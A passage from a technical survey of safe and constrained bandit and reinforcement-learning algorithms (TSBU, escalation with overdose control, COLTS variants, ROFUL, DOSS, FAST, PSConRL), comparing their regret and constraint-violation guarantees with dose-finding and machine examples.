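times. In the example, this is about 106 plays. If the arm's risk were just under 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would be the best arm, and an algorithm that gave up on it too early would have high regret in that case. For an arm that is only unsafe, TSBU's bound is 1.5 times the lower bound. For an arm that is both unsafe and less rewarding, the ratio can reach 2.5.

### Simulations on arthritis data

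Chen and colleagues took efficacy and infection rates from a published trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug at five doses, from 0 to 300 mg. With an infection limit of 0.21, the 75 mg dose is best, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe. They ran each algorithm 500 times, for 50,000 rounds each time. TSBU did best, followed by Thompson sampling on the reward with an ordinary confidence bound on the risk, which came ahead of a method that used confidence bounds for both. The simulated outcomes exactly matched the assumptions of the Beta posteriors, which may have helped the Bayesian methods.

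The simulated TSBU also used a larger level, about $1/t$, for which there is no proven regret bound. This level excludes unsafe arms sooner: for the arm with 1,000 plays at round 10,000, about 356 side effects are enough, instead of 390. In a separate test with arms 0.1 apart in both reward and risk, the larger level had lower average regret, but a few runs had very high regret. One reached about 2,100 after 50,000 rounds, so it must have played wrong arms about 21,000 times. A likely cause is that early bad luck excluded the best arm. An excluded arm produces no new data, so it can return only when $\delta$ has fallen far enough.

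Chen and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that limit the average risk of a randomised choice. In a four-arm problem with a clear best arm, each played unsafe arms at least 8,000 times in 50,000 rounds, compared with about 550 times for the method with two confidence bounds.

### The opposite direction: escalation with overdose control

A low quantile is an optimistic bound on risk. Using it keeps an arm available until the data show that the arm is unsafe, so the constraint is enforced only softly. Cancer researchers have long used posterior quantiles as cautious bounds instead. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC) for the first trials of a new drug in humans. Researchers run these trials to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, suffer severe toxicity. An overdose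 is any dose above it.

EWOC starts with a dose that clinicians believe is safe, and the trial stops if the first patient has a severe reaction. Each later patient gets the dose $x$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{maximum tolerated dose} < x \mid \text{data so far}) = q,$$

where $q$ is a preset limit such as 0.25. Toxicity rises with dose, so this is also the probability that the toxicity risk at $x$ is above the permitted share. EWOC therefore requires a *high* quantile of the risk to stay within the limit. A trial of the cancer drug ceritinib, which *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes, used a 25% limit of this kind.

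The table applies three rules to individual arms, with a threshold of 0.3. The low quantile uses $\delta = 1/(t+1)$ at round 10,000, and the other two rules use a flat prior.

| Side effects / patients | Chance that a sampled risk admits the arm | Low quantile | 25% overdose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 30% | admits | excludes |
| 0 / 3 | 76% | admits | admits |
| 3 / 5 | 7% | admits | excludes |
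| 280 / 1,000 | 92% | admits | admits |
| 300 / 1,000 | 49% | admits | excludes |
| 360 / 1,000 | under 0.01% | excludes | excludes |

The third row is treatment B from the earlier two-treatment example. The low quantile admits it, so B would keep its 18% share of patients. After the roughly 1,000 patients in that example, the $1/(t+1)$ level would exclude B only if the next six patients on it all had side effects. The level in the regret proof would require fourteen such patients in a row.

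In the first row, an untried arm with a flat prior has a 70% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the overdose limit excludes it. Three patients without side effects would be enough to admit the arm, but the rule prevents any patient from being assigned to it. With separate arms, a pessimistic learner can therefore only use arms that already meet the limit.

EWOC avoids this trap because it assumes a dose–toxicity curve instead of treating doses as separate arms, so each patient's result is informative about higher doses. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, give conditions under which the doses converge to the true maximum tolerated dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano make exploration even easier for their pessimistic algorithm by assuming that the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose, so a tiny dose reveals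 as much about toxicity as a full one. That assumption seems optimistic for real drugs.

EWOC's overdose limit is only as reliable as the posterior used to compute it, and its pessimism doesn't always keep dose increases small. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial with doses from 60 to 600 mg/m², a flat prior over that range and an initial $q$ of 0.3. If the first patient has no severe reaction, the formula sets the second dose at 222 mg/m², nearly four times the first.

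In their original simulations, Babb and colleagues found that EWOC overdosed fewer patients than a variant of the continual reassessment method, a common Bayesian design, and estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) compared EWOC at a fixed $q$ of 0.25 with versions that raise $q$ during the trial. Fixed EWOC caused the fewest severe reactions on average. But with six dose levels, it also treated the fewest patients at the correct dose in eight of ten scenarios, all except the two in which the lowest dose was correct. Patients given too low a dose may miss out on the drug's benefit, and using the next EWOC dose as the recommendation for later trials tended to make that recommendation too low as well.

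Many trials therefore raise $q$ towards 0.5 as data accumulate. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe one such trial, in which the next dose after 33 patients was 328 mg/m², with a 95% credible interval from 160.5 to 536.1. At $q = 0.5$ the dose is as likely to be an overdose as not, so little of the original protection is left. Raising $q$ on a fixed timetable can also increase the dose right after a severe reaction. Wheeler and colleagues prevent this by raising $q$ only after a patient has had no severe reaction.

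## COLTS: sampling the constraints as well as the reward

With separate arms, a learner that samples the risk at random excludes the best arm about half the time when that arm's true risk is exactly at the limit, and must then switch to an arm that may be much worse. In a linear problem, a bad sample loses less reward because the learner can scale the action down. If the best dose has a sampled risk of 0.303 and the limit is 0.3, the learner can give 99% of the dose and lose about 1% of the reward. The loss shrinks as the samples become more accurate.

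Gangrade and Saligrama use this in constrained linear Thompson sampling (COLTS). In each round, the learner draws a random version of the reward vector and every cost vector, then finds the best action for the drawn problem.

COLTS samples the constraints mainly for speed. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ be the unknown cost vectors and $C_1,\dots,C_m$ their limits. Safe-LTS adds the uncertainty term $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ to each estimated cost, which gives every constraint a curved boundary and slows the search for the best action. COLTS instead draws a cost vector $\tilde\mu_i$ for each constraint and requires $x^\top\tilde\mu_i \le C_i$. If the action set also has flat sides, the learner only has to maximise a linear function under linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which standard software solves very quickly.

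### One shared draw

The obvious design adds independent noise to the reward estimate and to each cost estimate. The difficulty is that, for a draw to be useful, the best permitted action $x_*$ must both satisfy every drawn constraint and have a drawn reward at least as high as its true reward. Gangrade and Saligrama call this local optimism. When it holds, the action that solves the drawn problem almost certainly either has a reward close to that of $x_*$ or is one the learner still knows little about.

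With independent noise, all $m+1$ draws have to be favorable. If each is favorable with probability 0.28, the chance that all ten are favorable with nine constraints is $0.28^{10}$, or about three in a million.

COLTS instead uses a single noise vector $\psi_t$, which it adds to the reward estimate and subtracts from every cost estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \psi_t, \qquad \tilde\mu_{i,t} = \hat\mu_{i,t} - \psi_t, \qquad \psi_t = \beta_t V_t^{-1/2}\eta_t .$$

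Here $\eta_t$ points in a uniformly random direction and has length $\sqrt{3d}$. Let $w = \beta_t\|x_*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ be the learner's uncertainty about $x_*$. If the confidence ellipsoids contain the true vectors, the reward estimate for $x_*$ is at most $w$ too low and each cost estimate is at most $w$ too high. The noise shifts all of them in the helpful direction by $x_*^\top\psi_t = w\,u^\top\eta_t$, where $u$ is a vector of length one. The single condition

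$$u^\top\eta_t \ge 1$$

therefore corrects every estimate together. Its probability is at least 0.28 in any dimension, however many constraints there are.

Suppose $x_*$ has a true reward of 0.8 and two costs that both equal their limit of 0.3, and that $w = 0.05$. In the worst case, the estimates are 0.75 for the reward and 0.35 for each cost, so $x_*$ appears to violate both limits. A draw with $u^\top\eta_t = 1.2$ shifts each estimate by $1.2w = 0.06$, which raises the reward to 0.81 and lowers each cost to 0.29. In the drawn problem, $x_*$ therefore satisfies both limits and has a reward above its true value of 0.8.

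Safe-LTS needed noise $1 + 2LS/C$ times as wide as usual because $x_*$ might be outside its certified set. COLTS does not need the extra width, because $x_*$ satisfies the sampled constraints when the draw is good. In the earlier two-drug example, Safe-LTS with ordinary noise tried the unknown drug B in 7% of rounds at a limit of 0.2, and almost never at 0.05. With COLTS's shared draw, a full dose of B looks better than drug A in about 49% of rounds at either limit, and whenever it looks better it also looks safe.

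The same coupling makes the sampled problem unreliable for judging safety, because an action whose sampled reward is too high also has sampled constraint values that are too low. The three variants of COLTS handle this differently.

Simulations by Gangrade and Saligrama show that independent noise works better than the calculation suggests. In a two-dimensional problem with up to 1,000 constraints, local optimism became exponentially rarer as they added constraints. But the share of draws whose best value reached the true best value stayed steady, which can also keep regret low. In a problem with nine constraints, independent noise gave about three times the regret of coupled noise and about two-thirds of the violation. Independent noise may well have guarantees of its own, but nobody has proved any.

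### S-COLTS: solve, then move back

S-COLTS is the hard-enforcement version. Its input is a known-safe action $x_0$ with a positive safety margin $\Gamma$, meaning that every cost of $x_0$ is at least $\Gamma$ below its limit. The learner doesn't need to know $\Gamma$. It proceeds as follows:

1. It plays $x_0$ repeatedly and keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on the margin for each constraint. It stops when every lower bound is at least half the corresponding upper bound, and takes the smallest lower bound as its estimate $\Gamma_0$. With high probability, $\Gamma_0$ lies between $\Gamma/2$ and $\Gamma$.
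2. It continues to play $x_0$ until its uncertainty about that action, including the sampling noise, is at most $\Gamma_0/3$. After that, $x_0$ almost certainly satisfies the drawn constraints, so the drawn problem has a solution.
3. In each later round, it draws $\psi_t$ and solves the drawn problem, which gives a preliminary action $b_t$.
4. It plays the mixture $\rho_t b_t + (1-\rho_t)x_0$, with the largest $\rho_t$ between 0 and 1 for which the mixture satisfies the constraints under every cost vector in the confidence ellipsoids.

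Suppose there is one constraint with a limit of 0.30. The known-safe action has an estimated cost of 0.11 and an uncertainty allowance of 0.01, so its worst plausible cost is 0.12. The preliminary action met the limit in the drawn problem, but its estimated cost is 0.33 with an allowance of 0.09, for a worst plausible cost of 0.42. The mixture is certainly acceptable if

$$0.42\rho + 0.12(1-\rho) \le 0.30,$$

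which gives $\rho = 0.6$. If the two expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture earns 0.56. The algorithm computes the allowance for the mixture directly, and this is often smaller than the weighted average used here, so the true $\rho_t$ may be somewhat larger.

Later, the learner might estimate the cost of the same preliminary action at 0.31, with an allowance of 0.02. The largest $\rho$ is then 0.86, and the mixture earns 0.71. The preliminary action is still slightly over the limit, so the learner keeps shortening the step no matter how much data it has.

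As in Safe-LTS, the certification step doesn't use the random draw, so the choice of sampling noise affects regret but not safety. The safety guarantee requires a correct radius, and the preprint's formula for the radius seems to contain an error. Its noise term is half of what the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives for the assumed noise level. Copying the formula into code would repeat the mistake of the designer in the earlier example who took $R$ to be 0.5.

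The opening phase can be very long. For two-dimensional actions, one constraint, a known-safe action $x_0$ of length one and $\delta = 0.05$, the preprint's formulas give about 37,000 rounds of playing $x_0$ if the margin is 0.25, and about a million if it is 0.05. Correcting the radius roughly triples both figures. If the known-safe action is the zero vector, its costs are exactly zero and the learner can skip this phase.

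### Directional scaling

S-COLTS adapts its scaling step from ROFUL, an optimistic algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues that picks the most promising action among those that might be safe and then shortens it. They treat the safe linear bandit as a problem of choosing directions. If the best action has a positive reward, it must be as long as the constraint and the action set allow, because a longer permitted action in the same direction would earn more, so a learner that has found the right direction only needs to find the length.

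Hutchinson and colleagues prove that if the best direction beats all others by a reward gap $\Delta$, the number of rounds ROFUL spends in wrong directions grows only like $\log^2 T$. The constants are again large. In two dimensions, with $S = R = \lambda = 1$, $C = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta = 0.2$ and a run of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about two million such rounds.

In simulations, ROFUL's advantage over the fixed-factor approach disappeared when the limit was between 0.05 and 0.25. The two approaches had similar average regret, and ROFUL's results varied more.

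ROFUL is hard to compute because it searches over the set of actions that *might* be safe. That set isn't convex, and with several constraints the search is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Gangrade and Saligrama estimate that the standard workaround for such a search needs about $(2d)^{m+1}$ linear programs per round, which is 3.6 trillion with nine dimensions and nine constraints. S-COLTS solves only one per round, but its regret bound is larger than ROFUL's by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

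### The price of moving back

With high probability, S-COLTS never violates a constraint and its regret is at most of order

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\Delta_0}{\Gamma}\Big)\sqrt{d^3T} \;+\; \frac{\Delta_0}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{d^2}{\Gamma},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_0$ is the reward gap between the best permitted action and the known-safe one. The second term is the cost of the opening phase.

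The factor $1 + \Delta_0/\Gamma$ comes from the scaling step. Suppose the gap $\Delta_0$ is 0.5 and the learner is uncertain by 0.01 about both the reward and the cost of an action at the limit. To lower the cost by 0.01, it has to move a fraction $0.01/\Gamma$ of the way towards the known-safe action. At a margin $\Gamma$ of 0.25, this is 4% of the way and reduces the reward by 0.02. At a margin of 0.05, it is 20% of the way and reduces the reward by 0.10. Adding the 0.01 uncertainty about the reward gives totals of 0.03 and 0.11, which are 3 and 11 times the original uncertainty.

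A small margin is therefore less of a problem when the known-safe action is already good. An action with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05 also has a factor of 3, but its opening phase adds about five times as much regret as that of the action with a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.25, because the phase's length depends on $1/\Gamma^2$.

Better algorithms can't remove this dependence. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a 2021 proof by Pacchiano and colleagues that regret must grow with $1/\Gamma$ under hard enforcement.

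### R-COLTS: many draws and no known-safe action

R-COLTS enforces the constraints softly and requires only that some permitted action exists. In each round it draws several samples of the reward and constraints, solves the problem each sample defines, and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward, without scaling the action back. If none of the sampled problems has a solution, it repeats the previous action.

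Round $t$ uses about $4\log(t^2/\delta')$ draws, where $\delta'$ is half the permitted failure probability. For an overall failure probability of 0.05, this is 19 draws in the first round and 90 in round 10,000. Each draw has at least a 28% chance of local optimism, so the chance that none of the 90 draws is locally optimistic is at most about one in seven trillion.

If at least one draw is locally optimistic, the highest drawn reward is at least the true best reward. The played action then falls short of the best reward by at most the amount its drawn reward exceeds its true reward, and it exceeds a limit by at most the amount its drawn cost falls below its true cost. Both errors shrink as the learner tries similar actions, and their totals over $T$ rounds are at most of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$. Neither bound depends on a margin or a reward gap.

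This repeated sampling replaces the posterior quantiles in the previous section. The largest of many draws behaves like a high quantile of the reward. Because the reward and cost samples share a noise vector, that draw also corresponds to a low quantile of the cost.

Like TSBU, it therefore keeps risky actions available until the data rule them out. In the first round it has no cost data, so it could choose the most harmful action in the set.

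### E-COLTS: one draw and forced exploration

E-COLTS makes only one draw per round, but it relies on Slater's condition, which requires some action to satisfy every constraint with a positive margin. Because that action is unknown, E-COLTS regularly plays a fixed list of actions that point in different directions. Eventually its estimates are accurate enough in every direction that any action with a positive margin almost certainly satisfies the drawn constraints. It also returns to the list when a drawn problem has no solution.

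The required number of these exploration rounds grows like $\sqrt t$. In two dimensions, with $R = S = L = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, roughly the first 680 rounds are all exploration, and so are about 2,900 of the first 10,000. The learner never checks whether the actions on the list are safe.

The total violation is again of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$. The main regret term has the factor $1 + \Delta/\Gamma$, evaluated at the action that makes it smallest, so the learner benefits from a good action without having identified it. A start-up term proportional to $1/\Gamma^4$ is 625 times larger at a margin of 0.05 than at 0.25. If no action has a positive margin, this regret bound no longer applies, but the bound for R-COLTS does.

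Gangrade and Saligrama expect that in practice the learner needs forced exploration only when a drawn problem has no solution. E-COLTS is then R-COLTS with a single draw, but without a regret proof. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, they name S-COLTS and R-COLTS as their two main variants, and the abstract doesn't mention E-COLTS. The main bounds for both variants have the same order as in the preprint.

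### What a known-safe action buys

A learner must choose its first action without data. If its assumptions don't establish that this action is safe, then the action is unsafe in some world consistent with those assumptions, and the total violation in that world is above zero after one round. No choice of noise or amount of computation changes this. Guaranteeing zero violation therefore requires an action known to be safe, either because someone supplies it or because the model implies it, as when a zero dose cannot violate the constraint.

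The problem is still hard when a safe action is known. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves that for every algorithm there is a problem on which either its regret or its total violation is at least of order $\sqrt T$. This holds even when all the clearly wrong choices are much worse than the best one, so that regret could grow logarithmically if the learner knew the constraints.

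After $T$ noisy measurements, the learner knows the position of the limit only to within about $1/\sqrt T$, which is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with noise of standard deviation 1. Because of this error, the learner either gives up reward by staying inside the limit or violates the constraint by going past it. An error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds adds up to 100.

The lower bound also applies to learners with a known-safe action. Their violation is zero, so their regret has to be of order $\sqrt T$ on the problems the bound covers. DOSS, the published version of the DOSLB algorithm, accepts violations instead. According to *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, its regret grows like $\log^2 T$, while its total violation is of order $\sqrt T$. If the designer ignores violations smaller than a fixed tolerance, the total of the remaining violations also grows only like $\log^2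 T$.

Chen and colleagues defend soft enforcement by arguing that a slightly higher dose has nearly the same effect on health, and that a limit on mean cost lets individual patients exceed it anyway. This is reasonable for small excesses, but the bounds don't distinguish small excesses from large ones. A total violation of 100 could mean 10,000 patients who are each 0.01 over the limit, or 100 patients who are each 1 over it.

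A middle option between zero violation and a total that keeps growing is to allow violations only during an initial search for a safe action. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proposes FAST, an algorithm that runs this search and then hands the safe action to a hard-enforcement method. FAST perturbs the cost estimates with coupled noise and plays the action with the largest safety margin under the perturbed estimates. If the best available margin is $M$, it finds an action with at least half that margin in about $d^3/M^2$ rounds, up to constants and logarithms. The violations during the search total about $d^3/M$.

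The total violation then stays bounded however long the run continues, so a known-safe action prevents a fixed amount of harm. That amount may be small compared with $\sqrt T$ in a long trial, but the first patients would bear all of it.

The table compares the methods, leaving out logarithmic factors and start-up terms. The factor $F$ is one plus the ratio of the reward gap to the safety margin.

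| Method | What it needs | Regret | Total violation | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | Known-safe action | $F\sqrt{d^3T}$ | 0 | One problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | Known-safe action | $F\sqrt{d^3T}$ | 0 | One linear program |
| ROFUL | Zero vector known to be safe | $d\sqrt T/C$ | 0 | NP-hard |
| FAST, then a hard method | Some action has a positive margin | $\sqrt{d^3T}/M$ | Bounded | Depends on the hard method |
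| E-COLTS | Slater's condition | Smallest $F$ times $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | One linear program |
| R-COLTS | Some action is permitted | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | Tens of linear programs |
| DOSS | Some action is permitted | $d\sqrt T$ | $d\sqrt T$ | NP-hard |

Requiring a known-safe action is much more demanding when conditions change from round to round, for instance with each patient's medical history. S-COLTS then needs an action that is safe for every patient by a known margin to keep its guarantee, which Gangrade and Saligrama consider unrealistic. A safe *policy* that picks a different treatment for each patient would be a more natural starting point, but the learner would also need to know the policy's safety margin for patients unlike any it has seen. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open. R-COLTS avoids the difficulty because it never moves back towards a safe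 action.

### Simulations

The preprint's main test is the one already described for Safe-LTS. It has nine dimensions and nine unknown constraints, each with a limit of 0.27, and consists of 100 runs of 50,000 rounds.

S-COLTS and Safe-LTS both used the zero vector as the known-safe action. Neither violated a constraint, and S-COLTS had slightly lower regret. The larger difference was in computing time. On a laptop, all the S-COLTS runs together took 18.7 minutes, while the Safe-LTS runs took 96.7 minutes, about 5.2 times as long. Gangrade and Saligrama left out the other hard-enforcement methods because earlier work had found that they performed similarly to Safe-LTS and were about 18 times slower on a problem of this size. They also left out DOSS because running it would have been impractical.

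The known-safe action in these runs was the zero vector, so S-COLTS could skip its opening phase. The results therefore do not include the tens of thousands of rounds that this phase can take with other known-safe actions.

Among the soft methods, R-COLTS with a single draw per round had a median regret of about 600 and a much larger total violation, roughly 3,300. The violation averaged 0.066 per round, or about a quarter of the limit. These violations partly explain the low regret, because a round adds nothing to regret when the learner earns more than the best permitted action would. One or two extra draws per round reduced regret substantially and increased the violation slightly.

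As in the Safe-LTS runs, the noise vectors had length 0.5, whereas the theory for COLTS requires $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2. At length 0.5, the condition $u^\top\eta_t \ge 1$ can never hold, so the COLTS regret theorems don't cover these results either. Gangrade and Saligrama chose the smaller length after pilot runs in which the drawn problem's best value almost always reached the true best value even with small noise. They recommend such small noise in practice but note that it doesn't always work.

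## Posterior sampling in CMDPs with long-run average costs

In a CMDP, actions also change the state of the system, so a choice that looks cheap now can lead to costly states later.

Suppose a machine is either running or resting. Each step of running earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear. While the machine runs, its operator can let it continue or try to pause it, and each attempt succeeds with unknown probability $\theta$. After one step of rest, the machine starts again. Average wear must not exceed 0.6 per step, so the machine may run at most 60% of the time.

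### One model per episode

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes. Strens first proposed it as a heuristic, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved a regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). In each episode, the learner draws a model from the posterior, follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends, and then updates the posterior with the transitions it has seen.

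The usual prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each observed transition adds one to the matching count. A Beta distribution is enough for the machine. If eight of ten attempts to pause have succeeded, a flat prior gives a Beta(9, 3) posterior for $\theta$.

The learner keeps one model for a whole episode because some plans take many steps. If it drew a new model at every step, it might set out for a distant state and turn back before arriving.

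The regret proof rests on a lemma about the true model $M^*$ and the model $M_k$ drawn for episode $k$. Given the history $\mathcal{H}_k$ up to that point, the two have the same distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid\mathcal{H}_k] = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid\mathcal{H}_k]$$

for any function $g$ that the history determines. This is true only if the prior is the distribution from which the world was actually drawn.

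Regret compares the value of the learner's policy $\pi_k$ with the best achievable value in the true model, which the learner can't compute. By the lemma, that best value equals, on average, the best value in the sampled model, which is the value of $\pi_k$ there. Expected regret is therefore the average difference between the value of $\pi_k$ in the sampled model and its value in the true model. This difference shrinks as the learner follows $\pi_k$ and collects data. For episodes of length $\tau$, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, Osband and colleagues obtain Bayesian regret of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

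The guarantee also carries over to any single world with positive prior probability, but a continuous prior such as the Dirichlet gives every single world probability zero, so this extension does not apply there.

### Solving the sampled problem by linear programming

With a limit on long-run average cost, the standard method for finding the best policy works with visit frequencies. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the long-run share of steps that the system spends in state $s$ with the learner choosing action $a$. For transition probabilities $p$, rewards $r$, costs $c_i$ and limits $C_i$, the problem is

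$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le C_i,$$

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1 .$$

The first condition on the second line requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The objective and constraints are linear in $\mu$, so this is a linear program with $SA$ unknowns. The policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

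If $\theta = 0.9$, the best policy runs the machine exactly 60% of the time. The other 40% must come from successful pauses, so attempts to pause take up $0.4/0.9$, or 44%, of all steps. The operator therefore tries to pause in 74% of running steps and lets the machine continue in the rest. No deterministic policy does as well, because always continuing breaks the limit and always trying to pause runs the machine only 53% of the time.

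Sampling makes the plan slightly wrong. If the learner draws 0.95 when the true value is 0.9, it does not try to pause often enough, and the machine runs 61.3% of the time, which is over the limit. The algorithm does not check for this violation.

### PSConRL and its two stopping rules

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) introduced PSConRL, which combines PSRL with this linear program. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) revised the algorithm and its proof. The learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the transition probabilities.

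The system never resets, so the algorithm must decide for itself when to draw a new model. An episode ends as soon as either of two things happens:

- The number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled since the episode began.
- The episode has become longer than the previous one.

(Both versions print the second inequality reversed.) Under the second rule, an episode can be at most one step longer than the one before it. In the first million steps, the learner therefore never follows one policy for more than about 1,400 steps at a time, which limits the damage from a bad draw.

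*Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) proposed the earlier CMDP-PSRL, which uses only the doubling rule. Its later episodes can last for a large part of the run.

### When no policy satisfies the sampled constraint

A sampled model may have no policy that meets the cost limit. Even an operator who always tries to pause runs the machine for a share $1/(1+\theta)$ of the time, so a limit of 0.6 is achievable only if $\theta$ is at least two thirds. After eight successes in ten attempts, 23% of posterior draws of $\theta$ are below two thirds.

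CMDP-PSRL then ignores the violated constraint for the whole episode. The 2023 version of PSConRL chooses actions uniformly at random, and the 2024 version takes the quickest route in the sampled model to the state it has visited least. None of these rules accounts for cost.

To show why the choice matters, Provodin and colleagues simulated a problem like the machine, with $\theta = 0.9$ and the limit lowered to 0.5275. Always trying to pause gives an average cost of 0.526, just under the limit, so almost 90% of draws from a flat prior are infeasible. When a draw is infeasible, CMDP-PSRL lets the machine run without interruption and learns nothing about $\theta$. Over five runs, CMDP-PSRL severely violated the limit, while PSConRL's average cost stayed close to the limit.

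Ignoring the constraint looks like a bad rule here. If CMDP-PSRL starts without any attempt to pause, the doubling rule gives it only about 20 draws in a million steps, and there is an 11% chance that all of them are infeasible. But the example also favors PSConRL because the least-visited state is rest, so exploring happens to be the safest thing the operator can do. In other problems, the least-visited state may be one the learner should avoid.

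Let $g$ be 1 if a model is feasible, meaning that it has a permitted policy, and 0 otherwise. The lemma then implies that a sampled model is exactly as likely to be infeasible as the true one. Provodin and colleagues assume that the true model is always feasible, so if the prior were correct, no draw would ever be infeasible. Infeasible draws occur because a standard Dirichlet prior also covers models that the assumptions exclude. Strictly speaking, the exploration rule therefore applies only when the theorem's assumption about the prior has already failed.

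### The regret bounds and the margin they need

For the 2023 version, the Bayesian regret bound is

$$O\big(HS\sqrt{AT\log(AT)} + H\sqrt{T}\log S\big),$$

or order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors. The same bound applies to the lost reward and to the excess of each cost over its limit. $H$ is an upper bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other, under the slowest policy that gets there eventually.

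Taken literally, $H$ is often infinite. An operator who occasionally tries to pause will eventually reach the resting state, but the time this takes grows without limit as the attempts become rarer. The 2024 version avoids this by replacing $H$ with the diameter $D$, which measures the time for the same transition under the *fastest* policy. For the machine, $D$ is 1.1. The known lower bound is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, so a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$ remains.

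Two steps in the 2024 proof's treatment of exploration seem to need further argument. The proof bounds the time to reach a target state in the sampled model, although the learner moves through the true one. It also requires the learner to try every action often enough, but the algorithm chooses only which state to visit.

CMDP-PSRL has a bound of order $T_M S\sqrt{AT}$ for the reward and for each cost, where $T_M$ is the longest expected time between any two states under any policy. Provodin and colleagues note that $T_M$ can be as large as $D^S$ in some problems. The analysis of Agarwal and colleagues also requires the system to be ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually visits every state. The machine is not ergodic, because it never rests if the operator never pauses.

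Slater's condition accepts any positive safety margin, but Agarwal and colleagues need one of at least

$$2ST_M\sqrt{\frac{14A\log(AT)}{\sqrt{T}}}$$

plus a smaller term. This ensures that the sampled problem has a solution once the learner has enough data. Their own test problem has six states, 16 actions and 50,000 steps. Even if $T_M$ were 1, its smallest possible value, the required margin would be 44. With costs between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1.

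PSConRL has a similar requirement, which the 2024 theorem states as a minimum run length. With 16 states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and a margin of 0.2, the condition in the proof holds only after about $7\times10^{15}$ steps. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) requires an even larger margin for a variant that tightens the limit to reduce net violation to zero.

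Regret bounds for reward alone are now much sharper. In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved that plain posterior sampling attains the minimax rate, the best possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. For $K$ episodes of $h$ steps each, the leading term of its Bayesian regret is of order $\sqrt{SAh^3K}$. Earlier proofs of comparable sharpness restricted the prior, for example by requiring independent beliefs about different states. The new result holds for any joint prior, including one in which an observation in one state changes beliefs about all the others. It covers unconstrained reward in episodes of fixed length and does not bound the costs that the learner incurs.

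### What a violation of order √T permits

Both versions of PSConRL define violation as the expected sum of $(c_i(s_t,a_t)-C_i)_+$ over all steps, so steps below the limit can't offset steps above it. No algorithm could keep that sum to order $\sqrt{T}$ on the machine. Even the best policy runs the machine 60% of the time, and each running step exceeds the limit of 0.6 by 0.4, which adds up to 240,000 over a million steps. The proofs bound the net total instead, so the guarantee is only cumulative.

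Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on dangerous ground, and the limit on average cost is 0.2. Over a million steps, the constraint permits 200,000 dangerous steps. A net violation of $\sqrt{T}$ would add 1,000 more. Multiplying by the factor $DS\sqrt{A}$ from the example above would raise that addition to 320,000, before constants and logarithms.

The bounds also assume that the CMDP is communicating, which means that for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. This is weaker than ergodicity because it allows a policy to avoid some states forever. But it rules out irreversible harm, such as a destroyed machine or a dead patient, because no policy leads back from those states.

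The guarantees need an assumption like this one. If one of two unmarked buttons destroys the machine, a learner with no other information can find out which only by pressing one, and half the time it then loses all future reward. Aggarwal and colleagues describe weakly communicating problems as the largest class for which one can hope for guarantees in every instance. This class is slightly larger than the one assumed here because it also allows states that the system eventually leaves for good.

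A Dirichlet prior with positive counts builds in the same optimism. It gives every transition a positive probability in every draw, so damage is never permanent in a sampled model. Because costs are capped at 1 per step, even a serious accident has almost no effect on the long-run average cost if the damage is repaired.

### Experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested CMDP-PSRL on a queue with room for five customers, where the learner controls the service and arrival rates, with a limit on each. Over 50 runs of 50,000 steps, the average reward approached the optimum of 4.47 and the average violation fell to zero. An optimistic algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, did much worse, although its results varied less between runs.

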